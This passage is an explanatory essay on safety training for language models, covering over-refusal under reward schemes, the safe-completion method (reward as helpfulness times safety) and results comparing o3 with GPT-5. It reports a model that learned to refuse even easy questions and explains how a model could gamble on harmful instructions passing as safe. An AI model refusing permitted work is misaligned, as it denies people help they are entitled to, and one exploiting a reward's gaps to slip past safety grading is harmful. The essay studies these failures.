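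The model in the maths experiment also couldn't avoid the penalty by declining to answer, since that would have counted as wrong and earned −1. When Che and colleagues gave declining a reward of 0, their model soon stopped answering even easy questions. Safety training usually accepts refusals, which makes it more like Che and colleagues' experiment, so the maths result is little evidence that safety training will avoid over-refusal.

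### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. It starts with two requests for the same dangerous technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise and the other begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen". OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. The requests in XSTest, by contrast, have similar wording but different intent.

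Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. One model rates its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and another rates its safety s from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's policy. The reward is

r = h × s

A refusal can score well on helpfulness if it explains itself and offers a useful alternative. With invented scores, the possible answers to a risky request might compare like this:

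| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation with safety advice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The model earns the most reward by giving as much help as the policy allows. A bare refusal earns little, so refusing isn't a safe fallback for the model as doing nothing is for the scissors. Minor violations also reduce the reward less than severe ones, whereas a fixed penalty P is the same for both.

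The weakness is that no answer can score below 0. If a bare refusal earned 0.1 and the model expected a 20% chance that full instructions would pass as safe, the instructions would earn 0.2 on average and be the better bet. Deterrence therefore depends on a good safe alternative. With the general explanation available at 0.6, the model would need a better than 60% chance of passing. (A Lagrangian penalty, which some other methods use for language models, can grow until violations are rare enough.)

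To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, rated answers to 2,000 requests connected with illegal activity:

| Comparison | Rated safe, refusal training | Rated safe, safe-completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion |
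|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the same model | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

On a broader set of about 9,000 requests, automatic graders rated the controlled version safer on requests of unclear intent and about as safe on the rest, except for slightly more violations on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests of unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones.

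The remaining violations were also milder. Among unsafe answers to requests related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled comparison also showed a shift towards milder violations.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, but some of this gain comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1, and adding safety advice raises it to 2, even if the user gets nothing they asked for. The experiments also changed the example answers, the policy and the reward together, so they don't show how much the severity scaling contributed. More recent work, such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusals but is meant to make them more constructive.

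### Where the comparison with robots fails

A better camera could show whether the blade is on the line, but the text of a request may not show the person's intent. Cui and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could send the same words, and asking for a reason wouldn't help much, because a thief can lie. More training can teach a model to recognise a Python process, but not to tell an honest shopkeeper from a thief by that question alone.

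A language model can often help partway with a request that might be harmful. The scissors have no such middle option, because even a small cut in the wrong place is a violation. For example, a model can describe common shoplifting methods in general terms, which helps a shopkeeper and tells a thief little that is new. OpenAI's policy treats questions about car theft this way.

Partial help can be the best choice even when the model can't tell who is asking. Suppose one in 1,000 people who send a certain chemistry question means harm. A full answer is worth 1 unit to the person asking but does 5,000 units of damage if that person means harm, so its average value is 1 − 5 = −4. A general answer is worth 0.6 and does 250 units of damage in that case, for an average of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Refusing is worth 0, so a model that could only answer fully or refuse would have to refuse everyone, including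 the 999 who mean no harm.
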